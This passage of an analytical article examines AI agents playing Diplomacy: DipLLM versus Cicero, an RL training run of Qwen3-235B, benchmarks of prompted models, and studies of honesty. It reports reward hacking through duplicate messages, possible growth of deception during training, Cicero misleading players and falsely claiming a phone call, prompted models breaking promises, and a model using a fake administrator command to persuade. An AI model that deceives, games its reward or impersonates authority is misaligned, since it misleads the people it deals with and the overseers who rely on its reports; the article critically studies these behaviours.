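The DipLLM paper reports that DipLLM needed only 1.5% of the data that Cicero required. This figure is rough, because the paper estimates Cicero's data from the number of graphics processors its builders used. It also excludes the human games used to train DipNet, the training of the value network, and the huge amount of text used to train Llama 3. DipLLM needed little new data partly because it relied on training done in earlier projects.

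A comparison with DipNet gives better evidence that a general model learns efficiently. The researchers fine-tuned DipNet and DipLLM on data from the same games. DipNet started ahead because it had already been trained on Diplomacy, but DipLLM overtook it after 100 games and led by 6.7 percentage points after 500. However, the two used different training methods, so DipLLM's lead may not be due entirely to its general model.

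### DipLLM against Cicero

The main comparison took place in no-press games between one copy of an agent and six copies of another, with the agents drawn at random from a pool of five. Besides DipNet, Cicero and DORA, the pool included DNVI, the version of DORA that started from human games. All the agents gave orders directly from their networks, without any search:

| Agent | Average score | Games won |
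|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% ± 0.1% | 22.3% |
| Cicero | 20.8% ± 0.3% | 20.5% |
| DNVI | 6.6% ± 0.1% | 4.3% |
| DORA | 5.7% ± 0.1% | 4.7% |
| DipNet | 1.8% ± 0.1% | 1.1% |

The margins are one standard error, so the gap of 2.2 points between DipLLM and Cicero is too large to be due to chance if the margins are right. But the paper does not give the number of games, and the margins are surprisingly small. If scores varied as much as in the Diplodocus tournament, a margin of 0.1 points would take about 80,000 games. The researchers may have played that many, or their margins may not include all the variation between games.

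Cicero also played without its planner, which was probably its greatest strength against people. The researchers argue that this is fair because any of the agents could add search later. In a separate test, DipLLM played without search against six copies of Cicero that used it. DipLLM still won more than one seventh of its games, even when the researchers gave Cicero more rounds of search.

Another experiment added search to DipLLM, which raised its score from 16.7% to 18.1% with five rounds and 20.2% with ten. The paper names Cicero as the opponent in one place and DipNet in another. Cicero seems more likely, because DipLLM scored 29.4% against DipNet without search. If so, DipLLM without search scored only slightly above the even share of 14.3% against six Ciceros.

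None of these games included messages, so they provide no evidence about Cicero as a negotiator. They did not use Cicero's dialogue model, intents or message filters, and its planner had no conversations as input. The published version of DipLLM cannot negotiate. The results show that a fine-tuned general model can match or beat Cicero's networks at choosing orders against other programs.

These results also do not show that DipLLM is the best no-press player, because the researchers did not test it against Diplodocus. They did not test it against people either. Its training data should make it somewhat familiar with human habits, but DORA's poor results with people show that success against programs may not carry over to games with people.

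In a pool with three prompted models, DipLLM averaged 60.7%, compared with 16.3% for o3-mini, 14.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7% for GPT-4o. So a small model with specialized training could choose much better orders than larger models without it. However, these opponents date from 2024 and early 2025, and the paper includes few details about how the researchers prompted them.

### Rewarding results instead

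A model trained by imitation depends on the quality of the program it copies, while reinforcement learning could in principle take it further because the model tries moves of its own. The DipLLM paper compares its method with two alternatives, again against six copies of DipNet. A model trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 23.4%, compared with 29.3% for DipLLM. Direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers labeled better and worse, scored only 1.2%. The labels were based on the rewards that followed each answer, and the paper attributes the low score to the ambiguity of such labels when many orders and players contribute to each outcome.

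The same ambiguity affects all training from results. France might let England have Belgium in 1901 and be saved by the resulting alliance in 1906, but a reward at the end of the game arrives hundreds of decisions after the concession. Rewarding every captured center gives faster feedback, but it teaches the model that giving up Belgium was a mistake.

Luck and the other six players make match results very noisy. Duffy and colleagues list the high variance of matches among the reasons Diplomacy had been impractical to study. If results varied as much as they did in the Diplodocus tournament, a developer would need about 1,600 games with each version of a model to detect an improvement of two percentage points at two standard errors.

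Games between language models are also expensive. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a training cost of about $30,000. If this covers both training runs in the study, which totaled 6,400 games, each game cost about $4.70, and the games were short. At that price, the 163 million practice games used to train the Stratego program Ataraxos would have cost more than $750 million.

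The developer also has to choose the model's opponents. Fixed opponents make progress easier to measure, but the model may learn tricks that work only against them. Copies of the model would improve along with it, and Li and colleagues cite several studies in which self-play with feedback made models more successful negotiators. But copies can develop conventions that suit only one another, as DORA's did. With a language model, these conventions could include private meanings for words. If "a quiet spring" came to mean an attack on Austria, the copies would coordinate well, but a human ally would not understand the message. A penalty for departing from the original model would reduce this risk, much as the anchor policy does in piKL.

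### Good Start Labs' training run

In December 2025, Good Start Labs trained Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, to play France in full-press Diplomacy. The model played against six copies of Grok 4 Fast, which did not change during training. The run took 95 hours and 3,184 games, and appears to be the successful one of the two runs that Yan and colleagues analyzed. The lab's page for the trained model, *Diplomacy RL*, gives the main results.

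The model learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It played groups of 16 games from the same starting conditions, and the algorithm compared each game's total reward with its group's average. If four games earned 3, 5, 6 and 10 points, the average would be 6, and the games would count as −3, −1, 0 and +4. The algorithm made the decisions in the best game more likely and those in the worst game less likely, even if the best game included blunders or the worst included good moves. Each update combined eight groups, or 128 games, so that some of these training errors would cancel out.

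The rewards came during the game:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gaining or losing a center | +1 or −1 |
| Each center above the starting three, in every phase | +0.2 |
| Sending a message in a phase with movement | +0.02 |
| Sending a message in another phase | −0.05 |
| Sending a malformed command | −0.1 |

Games stopped after ten phases, counting retreats and winter adjustments, so they normally ended by spring 1904. The model was therefore trained only on the opening years, and the reward could not reflect the later benefits of an alliance or most of the disadvantages of betraying an ally.

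Over 25 updates, the average reward rose from 2.20 to 7.01, while the average number of centers rose only from 3.93 to 4.87, about an even share of the 34 centers among the seven powers. Good Start Labs notes that these are training figures and that it had no separate test. The run stopped after 25 of the 240 planned updates, so it may not show how much the model could have improved.

Messages account for a large part of the reward. If France had held its final 4.87 centers from the first phase, which is impossible, it would have earned 1.87 points for gaining the extra centers and 10 × 0.2 × 1.87 = 3.74 for holding them, for a total of 5.61. Unless France often held more centers earlier than at the end, at least 1.4 points must have come from messages. At 0.02 points each, that is at least 70 messages in about seven movement phases.

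Yan and colleagues found direct evidence of this. The model had learned to send duplicate messages, an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The habit spread to its diary entries, which it also began to duplicate even though this earned no reward.

The other run failed because the model never learned to properly use the command that ends a phase, and its reward stopped improving. In the successful run, the model learned to use the command, and this change was visible from the sixth update, three updates before the rewards of the two runs diverged. At least some of what a model learns from reinforcement learning in such an environment is therefore how to operate the software.

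Reinforcement learning alone did not clearly improve Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, in the experiments with a library of skills.

### Turning the training back into a prompt

Yan and colleagues looked for other changes using sparse autoencoders, which break down a neural network's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognizable ideas. They ran the transcripts through a separate model, Gemma 3, and looked for features that became more or less active as training progressed. The Qwen model increasingly wrote like an emperor, with royal titles and references to Napoleon. It also issued more ultimatums, divided the map into "my" and "your" territory, and sometimes switched to other languages.

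To test whether the habits that grew during training were useful, the researchers described ten of them in a prompt, with examples, and gave it to an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. The model's average game score was 43.65, compared with 38.20 with the standard prompt, an increase of 14.2%.

This would mean that a prompt can capture some of what the model learned, but the evidence is weaker than reported. The paper describes ten games with each prompt and gives a p-value of 0.006, meaning that chance alone would produce such a large difference less than 1% of the time. That p-value is consistent with 20 games per prompt, but with ten, the same averages and spreads give about 0.06. The prompt also combined changes in tone with strategic advice, such as attacking Germany and taking more risks in the opening, so it is unclear which part helped.

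### Did training make the model less honest?

The reward did not directly encourage the model to keep its promises. If the model won a center by breaking a promise, it earned a point immediately, and because games ended by 1904, the victim had little time to retaliate. One would therefore expect deception to increase during training.

When Yan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 look for trends in summaries of the games, it suggested that the model had grown more deceptive. One of its hypotheses was that the model increasingly offered peace or a demilitarized zone just before attacking. The researchers then tested whether such hypotheses helped others tell early transcripts from late ones. Three language models judged pairs of short excerpts, and a hypothesis about proposing pacts while secretly planning to attack did not significantly improve their accuracy. In a similar test, people who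 read the hypothesis about growing deception chose correctly only 25% of the time, worse than without it.

These tests neither confirm that deception increased nor rule it out. Each excerpt was only about 250 tokens, or fewer than 200 words. An offer of peace looks the same whether or not an attack follows, so a judge also needs to see the sender's private plans or later orders. The test with people had only about 15 responses per hypothesis. A better test would compare promises with orders in games played before and after training, and check the model's diary for evidence of what it had planned.

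### Does the training help with other tasks?

Duffy (2026), in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, reports that training Qwen3-235B on Diplomacy improved its performance by more than 10% on other games, such as the cooperative card game Hanabi and the word puzzle Wordle. The model also did better on Tau2, a test of customer support, and on AssetOpsBench, IBM's test of industrial tasks such as monitoring equipment. Duffy's explanation is that Diplomacy and customer support both require a model to keep track of context, adapt to changing priorities and communicate strategically.

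The article does not report margins of error or the number of test runs. Duffy is also chief executive of Good Start Labs, which has a commercial interest in the result. The company uses games to produce training data for AI developers, according to Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games*. Duffy says one of these developers, the American company Arcee, trains its Trinity models in the Diplomacy environment. This shows demand for such training, but not how much it helps.

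A simpler explanation for the gains may be that the model got practice at making long sequences of tool calls, which tests of AI agents often require too. By the end of its training, the Qwen model was taking an average of 221 turns per game and using 12 software tools to read the rules, check the board, send messages and submit orders. It may have become better at this without learning anything about strategy or negotiation that carries over to other tasks.

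*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), a paper on a simulated company for training AI agents, takes a more skeptical view of games as training. It argues that agents trained in simplified environments may learn shortcuts that work only there, and recommends realistic simulations of office work instead. The duplicate messages in Good Start Labs' run are an example of such a shortcut.

A control experiment could distinguish between these explanations. For the same number of updates, one copy of Qwen3-235B would train on full Diplomacy and another on a version with the same tools and game length but no negotiation. If both improved equally at customer support, the benefit would not depend on negotiation. A third copy, trained on a long task unrelated to strategy, would test whether the benefit depended on the game.

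## How well prompted models play

The most detailed published test of how well prompted general-purpose language models play full-press Diplomacy is the benchmark by Duffy and colleagues. The model under test plays 20 games as France, and copies of Devstral-Small play the other six powers. Games without a winner stop at the end of game year 1925. Fixing the country and the opponents removes some of the luck from the results. The researchers used their simpler prompts to see how the models play without much coaching.

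### Reading the game score

The game score adds up years survived, centers and a bonus for an early win. The published formula does not specify how to count the years, but average scores between 29 and 42 are possible only if 1925 counts as 25.

| Result for France | Years | Centers | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated in 1910 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Survives with its 3 starting centers | 25 | 3 | 0 | 28 |
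| Survives with 12 centers | 25 | 12 | 0 | 37 |
| Wins in 1925 with 18 centers | 25 | 18 | 0 | 43 |
| Wins in 1915 with 18 centers | 25 | 18 | 10 | 53 |

Under the formula, a winner gets credit for all 25 years even if the game ends early. If only the years played counted, the bonus for winning early would just replace the missing years, and a win in 1905 would score no higher than one in 1925.

A France that survives without ever expanding scores 28, so the last column below shows how far each model got beyond that:

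| Model | Average score | Points above 28 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 13.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 11.5 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 7.4 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 3.6 |
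| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1.4 |

The paper does not label the margins, but they are probably 95% confidence intervals, since treating them that way reproduces a p-value reported for o3 and Kimi-K2. If so, o3 clearly did better than Qwen3-235B and the five models below it, but o3's lead over the other models in the top six could be due to chance.

An average score doesn't show how often a model won. A model could average 41.2 by finishing every game with about 16 centers, or by winning half its games, each in 1920, and finishing the rest with nine or ten centers. o3's margin better fits a mixture like the second, because its scores would barely vary if it finished every game with 16 centers.

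The scores partly follow general ability. They have a correlation of 0.65 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, so those ratings account for about 42% of the variation in scores. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest Arena rating of the twelve models but came sixth in Diplomacy, while Qwen3-235B had the fourth-highest rating and came seventh.

If the leading models' results vary as much as o3's, detecting a two-point difference between them at two standard errors would take more games, about 100 per model. Twenty games cost $15 for Mistral-Small and $250 for o3, so 100 games with o3 would cost about $1,250.

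### o3 and Kimi-K2 with and without messages

The other powers continued to rate their relationship with o3, one of the two highest-scoring models, favorably even when it had a large army, but they rated the other, Kimi-K2, much worse. Duffy and colleagues suspected that good relations held o3 back by making it reluctant to take centers from its allies. To explore this, they ran the same benchmark on both models without messages.

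| Version of the game | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| With messages | 0.65 points | 0.79 |
| Without messages | 3.1 points | 0.021 |

This is fairly good evidence that o3 was the stronger of the two without messages, at least as France against these opponents. It is much weaker evidence that messages hurt o3's play. The lead o3 held changed by 2.45 points between games with and without messages, and the p-values and margins imply a standard error of about 2.8 points for that change, so chance alone would produce a change at least this large nearly 40% of the time.

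The change, if real, has more than one possible explanation. Duffy and colleagues report only the gap between the models, so o3 may have played better without messages or Kimi-K2 may have played worse. Kimi-K2 often negotiated by threatening its neighbors, which it could not do without messages. A more direct test of the researchers' idea would compare how often o3 took a weakly defended center within its reach when the owner was an ally and when it was not.

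The missing scores also make it impossible to calculate how much either model gains from conversation. Cicero gained nearly four percentage points from it in games against copies of itself.

### Negotiation tactics and success

A December 2025 study of human games by Li and colleagues gives some idea of what successful negotiators do. The researchers sorted the content of Diplomacy messages into eight tactics, grouped under Aristotle's three modes of persuasion (credibility, logic and emotion), and measured how often each tactic appeared in 4,000 games from webDiplomacy. The site's administrator had chosen games with several experienced players and no missed turns.

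Qwen3-8B labeled the messages. The researchers had tested several models and prompts on 128 messages that three team members had labeled. With detailed instructions and examples, Qwen3-8B agreed moderately well with those three on average, and better than paid crowd workers did. It was reliable on apologies and compliments but less reliable on personal thoughts.

The last column shows how strongly the use of each tactic during a game year correlated with the number of centers the player gained that year:

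| Tactic | What the message does | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Game move | Discusses plans or goals for a move | 0.24 |
| Rapport | Builds trust and understanding | 0.20 |
| Sharing information | Passes on what a third player did or may do | 0.18 |
| Reasoning | Speculates about moves or justifies them | 0.18 |
| Apology | Expresses regret about a past move | 0.18 |
| Compliment | Praises the recipient or their moves | 0.15 |
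| Reassurance | Encourages the recipient about their position | 0.15 |
| Personal thoughts | Reveals the writer's opinions or feelings | 0.13 |

All of these relationships are weak. Even the strongest accounts for less than 6% of the variation in centers gained. Using the tactics and message length to predict whether a player would gain centers gave the right answer about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

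The correlations do not establish that the tactics caused the gains. Players who write more use more of every tactic, and they may also be more committed or more skilled. Gains can also prompt certain messages. For example, a player who takes a neighbor's center has a reason to apologize, so apologies may correlate with gains without contributing to them.

Li and colleagues partly dealt with the first problem by controlling for message length. Discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with gains, with coefficients of 0.54 and 0.51. Reassurance (−0.25), sharing information (−0.15) and personal thoughts (−0.05) now had negative coefficients. They also let the effect of each tactic vary with message length, so these coefficients do not describe a message of typical length.

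Another comparison matched each game's winner with a randomly chosen loser at times when both had the same number of centers. Winners used more of the tactics, and the differences were clearest at five and six centers. This makes it less likely that winners negotiated more only because they were already ahead, although they may still have been more active players in general.

To compare people with language models, Li and colleagues took 1,000 negotiations from the same games and had three open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters write the next reply. Magistral, the largest, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A version of Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from it, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three gave less reassurance and revealed fewer personal thoughts than people did. The models made detailed proposals but sounded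 formal and certain, whereas people joked, teased each other, returned to old agreements and admitted being undecided.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 18,420 human messages from periods in which the writer had gained supply centers. This brought all three models' messages closer to those of people, most noticeably in rapport, compliments and apologies. The gaps in reassurance and personal thoughts largely remained.

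Those remaining gaps may not matter much for winning, since neither tactic was associated with gains after controlling for length. Li and colleagues did not have the models play games, so it is unknown whether writing more like humans improves results. A more human style might help more against human opponents than against other models. In Duffy and colleagues' persuasion experiment with Mistral-Small, sincere apologies, like lies, worked much better than reasoned argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved almost nothing unless it used the fake administrator command.

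### Why a high score is not a rating against people

The France benchmark results suggest that the six Devstral-Small opponents seldom took advantage of a weak neighbor. Gemma 3 12B held only about four centers on average as France, and a competent neighbor would usually eliminate such a weak power within 25 years. Yet the margin on Gemma's score is only one point. A single elimination in 1910 would have doubled that margin, so Gemma was almost certainly not eliminated early in any of its 20 games.

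Against such opponents, a model can score well by expanding steadily and giving orders that work. It has little need to detect a planned betrayal or to stop six players from joining forces against it. Devstral-Small itself won nearly all its games as France once it had better instructions, so even a small model can beat weak opponents consistently. Very easy opponents can also hide large differences in skill. In the test by Yao and colleagues, o1-preview won a year sooner than the human player, but the other powers never moved, so the result doesn't show that it was the better Diplomacy player.

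A rating against people would require games that connect the models with people. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, explain how Google DeepMind and Kaggle calculate ratings for language models in Game Arena, their collection of competitive games. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player *i* a strength *γ<sub>i</sub>* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = *γ<sub>i</sub>* / (*γ<sub>i</sub>* + *γ<sub>j</sub>*).

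If o3 beats Devstral-Small in 90% of two-player games, o3's strength is nine times Devstral-Small's. If a person also beats Devstral-Small 90% of the time, the formula predicts an even match between that person and o3, even if they have never played each other. Elo ratings express the same strengths on a scale where each tenfold increase adds 400 points.

No person has played in the France benchmark, so there is no data for calculating such a link. Having experienced players take the French seat for 20 games would be an easy way to create one. The resulting prediction would still depend on the assumption that one number captures a player's strength against every opponent, which is doubtful in Diplomacy. DORA, for example, did well against a network that imitates people but not against people.

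Game Arena's ranking covers ten games, including chess, poker and a bargaining game, but not Diplomacy. All ten are contests between two players or two teams, so when the seat matters, the organizers can have two models play the same starting position twice, swapping seats for the second game. A fair Diplomacy ranking would have to rotate each model through all seven countries, because a model that does well as France might do badly as Austria.

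A seven-player game also doesn't produce a simple winner and loser. A ranking could compare the final supply center counts of every pair of players, which gives 21 comparisons per game. But these would not be independent, since one successful alliance affects many of them. Plomecka and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. Their scheduling software counted each game between two teams as four results, which exaggerated the amount of evidence.

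The scheduling method could make Diplomacy rankings more affordable. Once the software has determined with more than 95% confidence which of two models is stronger, it starts scheduling fewer matches between them. In the eight games without the counting error, this saved about 62% of the matches. In Diplomacy, organizers could stop comparing o3 with Gemma after a few matches and spend the money on close pairs such as o3 and Kimi-K2.

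### Rankings of newer models

The models in the France benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and there is little good evidence of how well later ones play. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, an undated table of 15 models, puts Gemini 3 Pro first with 60%. Grok 4 Fast and o3 follow with 58% each, Claude Opus 4.5 has 57%, and AFM-4.5B, a small model, is last with 31%. The page has no margins of error and no explanation of what the percentages measure, who the opponents were or how many games the models played. It also uses each model's best public result, which favors models with more attempts.

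Five of the models also appear in the France benchmark:

| Model | France benchmark | Diplomacy Arena |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 | 58% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 | 57% |
| o4-mini | 39.1 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 | 38% |

The two rankings match except that Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are swapped. Two unrelated rankings of five models would agree this closely only about 4% of the time, so the table probably measures something related to playing strength. But the agreement does not show that the gaps among the top models are meaningful, and the two rankings may not be independent. CodeSOTA also sells private environments of this kind, so it has an interest in showing that they can distinguish between models.

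A chart from September 2026 placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra far ahead of other models in Diplomacy skill. The chart appeared in secondary sources, and its underlying results and methods do not seem to be public, so it is not usable evidence of the lead or its size.

Wu and colleagues' games from April 2026 have a clear method but cover few models. They show only one thing about GPT-5.4's strength, which is that it plays much better than the small Qwen3-8B.

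Another ranking from 2026 compares prompts instead of models. In the league described on Softmax's *Cogplomacy* page, people submit a prompt and Anthropic's Claude plays from it. Claude plays all seven seats except any filled by simple scripted players. The software assigns the countries, and the players know one another only by country, so they cannot recognize an ally from an earlier game. If nobody reaches 18 centers before the time limit, each player's score is its share of the centers.

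After 475 rounds, the best of the seven entries had a rating of 1,158 and the worst had 850. Softmax does not explain how it calculates the ratings, but if they work like Elo ratings, the best entry would beat the worst about 85% of the time. Unless some entries are scripted players, this difference comes from the prompts alone. A ranking of models that uses a single prompt may therefore partly measure which model that prompt suits.

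### No direct match with people or Meta's agents

Purely prompted models do not appear to have played Diplomacy against people, Cicero or Diplodocus in any published games. Duffy and colleagues say future work should include games against people. In the original AI Diplomacy project, as Every describes it, seven language models at a time played one another.

The closest comparisons with Cicero involved Richelieu, which had a memory of practice games, and the fine-tuned agent in *DipLLM*, which played without messages. It is therefore unknown whether the best prompted models would match Cicero's results against people.

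A match between a prompted model and Cicero would be fairly easy to arrange. Meta AI published Cicero's code and offered researchers access to the model on request, and Wongkamjan and colleagues have already used Cicero in new games. A prompted model could play full-press games against six copies of Cicero, rotating through the countries, with sum-of-squares scoring. In that seat, another Cicero would average 14.3%, and the agent that imitates human messages and orders scored 4.5%.

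If results varied as much as in the Diplodocus tournament, 280 games would give a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. That would be enough to distinguish a model that plays about as well as Cicero from one that plays only about as well as the imitation agent. Running the language model would cost about $3,500 at o3's benchmark price of $12.50 per game, and probably less because games under Cicero's rules stop in 1908.

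The reverse match, with one Cicero among six copies of the prompted model, would also be useful. But Cicero's predictions are based on human play, so a prompted model could beat it without being the better player against people.

Only games with people would answer that question, and they cost more. Wongkamjan and colleagues paid each player $70 or more. At that rate, 50 games with six people and one prompted model would cost at least $21,000 and give a standard error of about four points, similar to that of Diplodocus.

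## Honesty about intentions in Cicero and in prompted models

Suppose England has an army in Belgium and promises to support France's move from Marseilles to Burgundy this turn. When the players reveal their orders, the English support is missing and the attack stalls. France can see that England broke its promise, but not why. All five descriptions below fit what France saw:

| Description | What happened | Evidence needed |
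|---|---|---|
| Broken promise | England did not give the promised order, for whatever reason | The message and the orders |
| Lie | England was already planning to hold when it made the promise | Its plan at that moment |
| Sincere change of plan | England meant to give the support, then decided to hold after a warning from Germany | Its plans before and after the warning |
| Omission | England decided to hold, then wrote to France again without mentioning it | The later plan and the later messages |
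| Error of execution | England tried to help but wrote a support order for Gascony's move instead of Marseilles's | Its plan at the deadline and the order |

Only the evidence in the first row is public. The descriptions also overlap, since a sincere change of plan becomes an omission if England has time to tell France and doesn't. A lie doesn't always lead to a broken promise, because England might promise support while planning to hold, then decide that the attack suits it and give the support after all. If a German attack on Belgium cuts the support, England has kept its promise even though France gained nothing.

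When an ally doesn't do what it promised, France loses the turn whatever the reason, but the reason should affect what France does next. An ally that wrote the wrong order may only need clearer instructions, while one that lied will probably lie again. Researchers need the player's plan to tell a mistake from a lie. Cicero's planner records its plan as orders, but a prompted model has at best a plan that it wrote when the software prompted it for one.

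### The charge against Cicero

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, call Cicero "an expert liar". They examined transcripts of its games and found many deceptions that the Cicero paper had not reported. They contrast these with the paper's description of Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" and with the claim by Mike Lewis, a member of the team that built it, that it would "never intentionally backstab".

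The two sides use different standards of honesty. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others for some purpose other than telling the truth. Their definition requires only a pattern of behavior that people would call deceptive in a human, not that the program have beliefs or goals. They also say that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and upheld afterward. By that standard, a player who makes a sincere promise but breaks it after changing plans has been dishonest.

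Meta's researchers had the narrower aim of making Cicero's messages match the orders it planned when it sent them. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that its messages occasionally contradicted its plans. The team's denial on Reddit that Cicero lied intentionally fits this standard.

In the most serious example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero cannot simply have changed its plans, because it had agreed to the attack before it reassured England.

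Cicero clearly misled England, but the order of the messages does not prove that it planned to. There are at least three other explanations:

- Cicero's planner starts again after every message, so it could have dropped the attack while writing to England and returned to it later.
- The promise may have been about a later turn. Cicero's statements about later turns come from a network that imitates human discussion, with no plan behind them.
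- The dialogue model may have contradicted a current plan to attack, and the filter for such mismatches may have missed it. The message would then have misstated the plan, which makes this the closest of the three to a lie.

Records of Cicero's planned orders at the time of each message could show which of the three explanations is right. None of them involves a decision to deceive England, and Cicero's design has no step that invents a false plan to show a victim. However, its filter for strategically harmful messages compares how well the planned orders would do after each candidate message. If Cicero plans to attack England, a message that reassures England will tend to score better than one that alarms it. The filter can therefore favor misleading messages, which supports Park and colleagues' view that a program can acquire deceptive behavior without any intention to deceive.

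In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, but soon afterward it proposed to Germany that they attack England. Cicero may have sincerely changed its plan, since the transcript doesn't show that it was planning an attack when it made the agreement. If Cicero didn't tell England about the change, that was also an omission.

In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to make safe gains in Turkey and then attack Austria. Cicero broke its promise, but again there is no evidence of what it planned when it made the agreement. Its explanation could have been true, because its planner does predict what Russia will do. But the dialogue model does not receive the planner's reasons, so it probably wrote what a human player might say in that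 situation.

The last example, from Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's builders, does not involve orders. Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes during a game, and when a player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The statement was false, and Park and colleagues suggest that it may have increased the other player's trust. But it did not concern Cicero's intentions in the game, so a system that checks messages against planned orders cannot catch it. Meta's researchers also bear some responsibility for the false impression that Cicero was human, since they had entered it in the league without telling its opponents.

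These examples refute Lewis's claim if "backstab" means attacking an ally, because Cicero's planner chooses such attacks whenever they score better. They give much weaker support to the label "expert liar", because Park and colleagues chose striking cases and did not estimate how often Cicero deceived people. In the 24 later games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, Cicero's messages contained detectable broken promises less often than people's did.

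Jonathan May, who worked on that study, offers a third view in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). He calls Cicero's messages "garbage" that repeats what Diplomacy players have said before and does not reflect what Cicero is doing. If he were right, the messages would be neither honest nor part of a scheme. His description fits the phone call well but is too strong in general, because experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan.

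### How often prompted models break promises

Duffy and colleagues measured promise-keeping by four prompted models, each of which played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o identified promises in France's messages, selecting the one it was most confident about if it found several. Another copy compared the promise with France's next orders and counted direct violations, indirect violations and failures to act as broken promises.

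The average rate of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. The results also varied greatly by type of promise:

| Model | Non-aggression | Non-interference | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

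Three of the four models broke promises of support most often, while Mistral-Small broke promises of joint attacks slightly more often than promises of support. All four kept promises to leave another player alone much more often.

The judging was only moderately reliable. The researchers had three versions of GPT-4o, which differed only in how much randomness they used, judge 50 messages. They agreed 84% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.5. The formula is

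*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so these figures imply that the judges would have agreed about 68% of the time by chance. Since all three were the same model, they could also share the same mistakes. A sample labeled by people would be a better test of accuracy.

A model's overall rate of broken promises also depends on what it promises. Of Kimi-K2's promises, 47.9% were about joint attacks, compared with 5.4% of Mistral-Small's. If both had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, Kimi-K2 would have broken 48.4% and Mistral-Small 47.5%, almost the same share. Both rates would still have been well above Gemini's.

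### Unwilling or unable?

Duffy and colleagues interpret the pattern as strategic, with models making promises that are easy to keep and breaking those that would most limit their freedom. But the promises that models broke most often are also the hardest to carry out. A model can keep a non-aggression pact by doing nothing, and many of these models already ordered more than half of their units to hold. To keep a support promise, a model has to remember the agreement and write an order that exactly matches another player's move.

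Invalid orders alone probably do not explain the broken promises. The rules engine rejected 6% to 14% of all orders, while the models broke about 66% to 76% of their support promises. However, the engine may have rejected supports for foreign units more often than other orders. The models may also have broken promises by accident because they lost the details in their diary summaries or supported the wrong move. The judge could add errors too. For example, if France promised in spring to give support in fall, a judge that looked only at the spring orders could count the promise as broken.

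A rough calculation suggests how large these effects would have to be if each model were as willing to keep a support promise as a non-aggression pact. Gemini kept 81.1% of its pacts but only 34.2% of its support promises, so 58% of the support promises it was willing to keep would have failed for other reasons. The same calculation gives 44% for Kimi-K2, 61% for Qwen3 and 66% for Mistral-Small. These rates are high but not implausible for models whose orders to support a move succeeded only about half the time. The models may also have been less willing to keep support promises, since a unit that gives support cannot do anything else that turn.

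The non-aggression column is therefore better evidence about the models' choices. A model usually has to order an attack to break such a pact, and it rarely does that by accident. Kimi-K2 broke about half of its pacts and Gemini about a fifth, and mistakes in support orders cannot explain that gap. The gap does not show that Kimi-K2 lied more, because it may have planned to keep its pacts when it made them and decided to attack later. Duffy and colleagues do not report how many pacts each model made, and eight games may contain few of them.

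Researchers could measure how much ability matters by replaying turns in which a model broke a promise to support another player. In half of the replays, the prompt would include the promise and the exact order needed to keep it. If the model then usually gave the support, most of the original failures were probably accidents, but if it still did not, it was probably unwilling.

### Separating the plan, the announcement and the action

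Researchers have to record an agent's plan before its message to identify lies. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this in six simple economic games, but not in Diplomacy. In each round, five players each wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then chose what to do. They announced in turn and could read the earlier announcements. After each round, they saw the results and rated how much they trusted one another. The study covered GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, with 20 ten-round trials in each of 126 setups.

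Comparing the three stages gives four possibilities:

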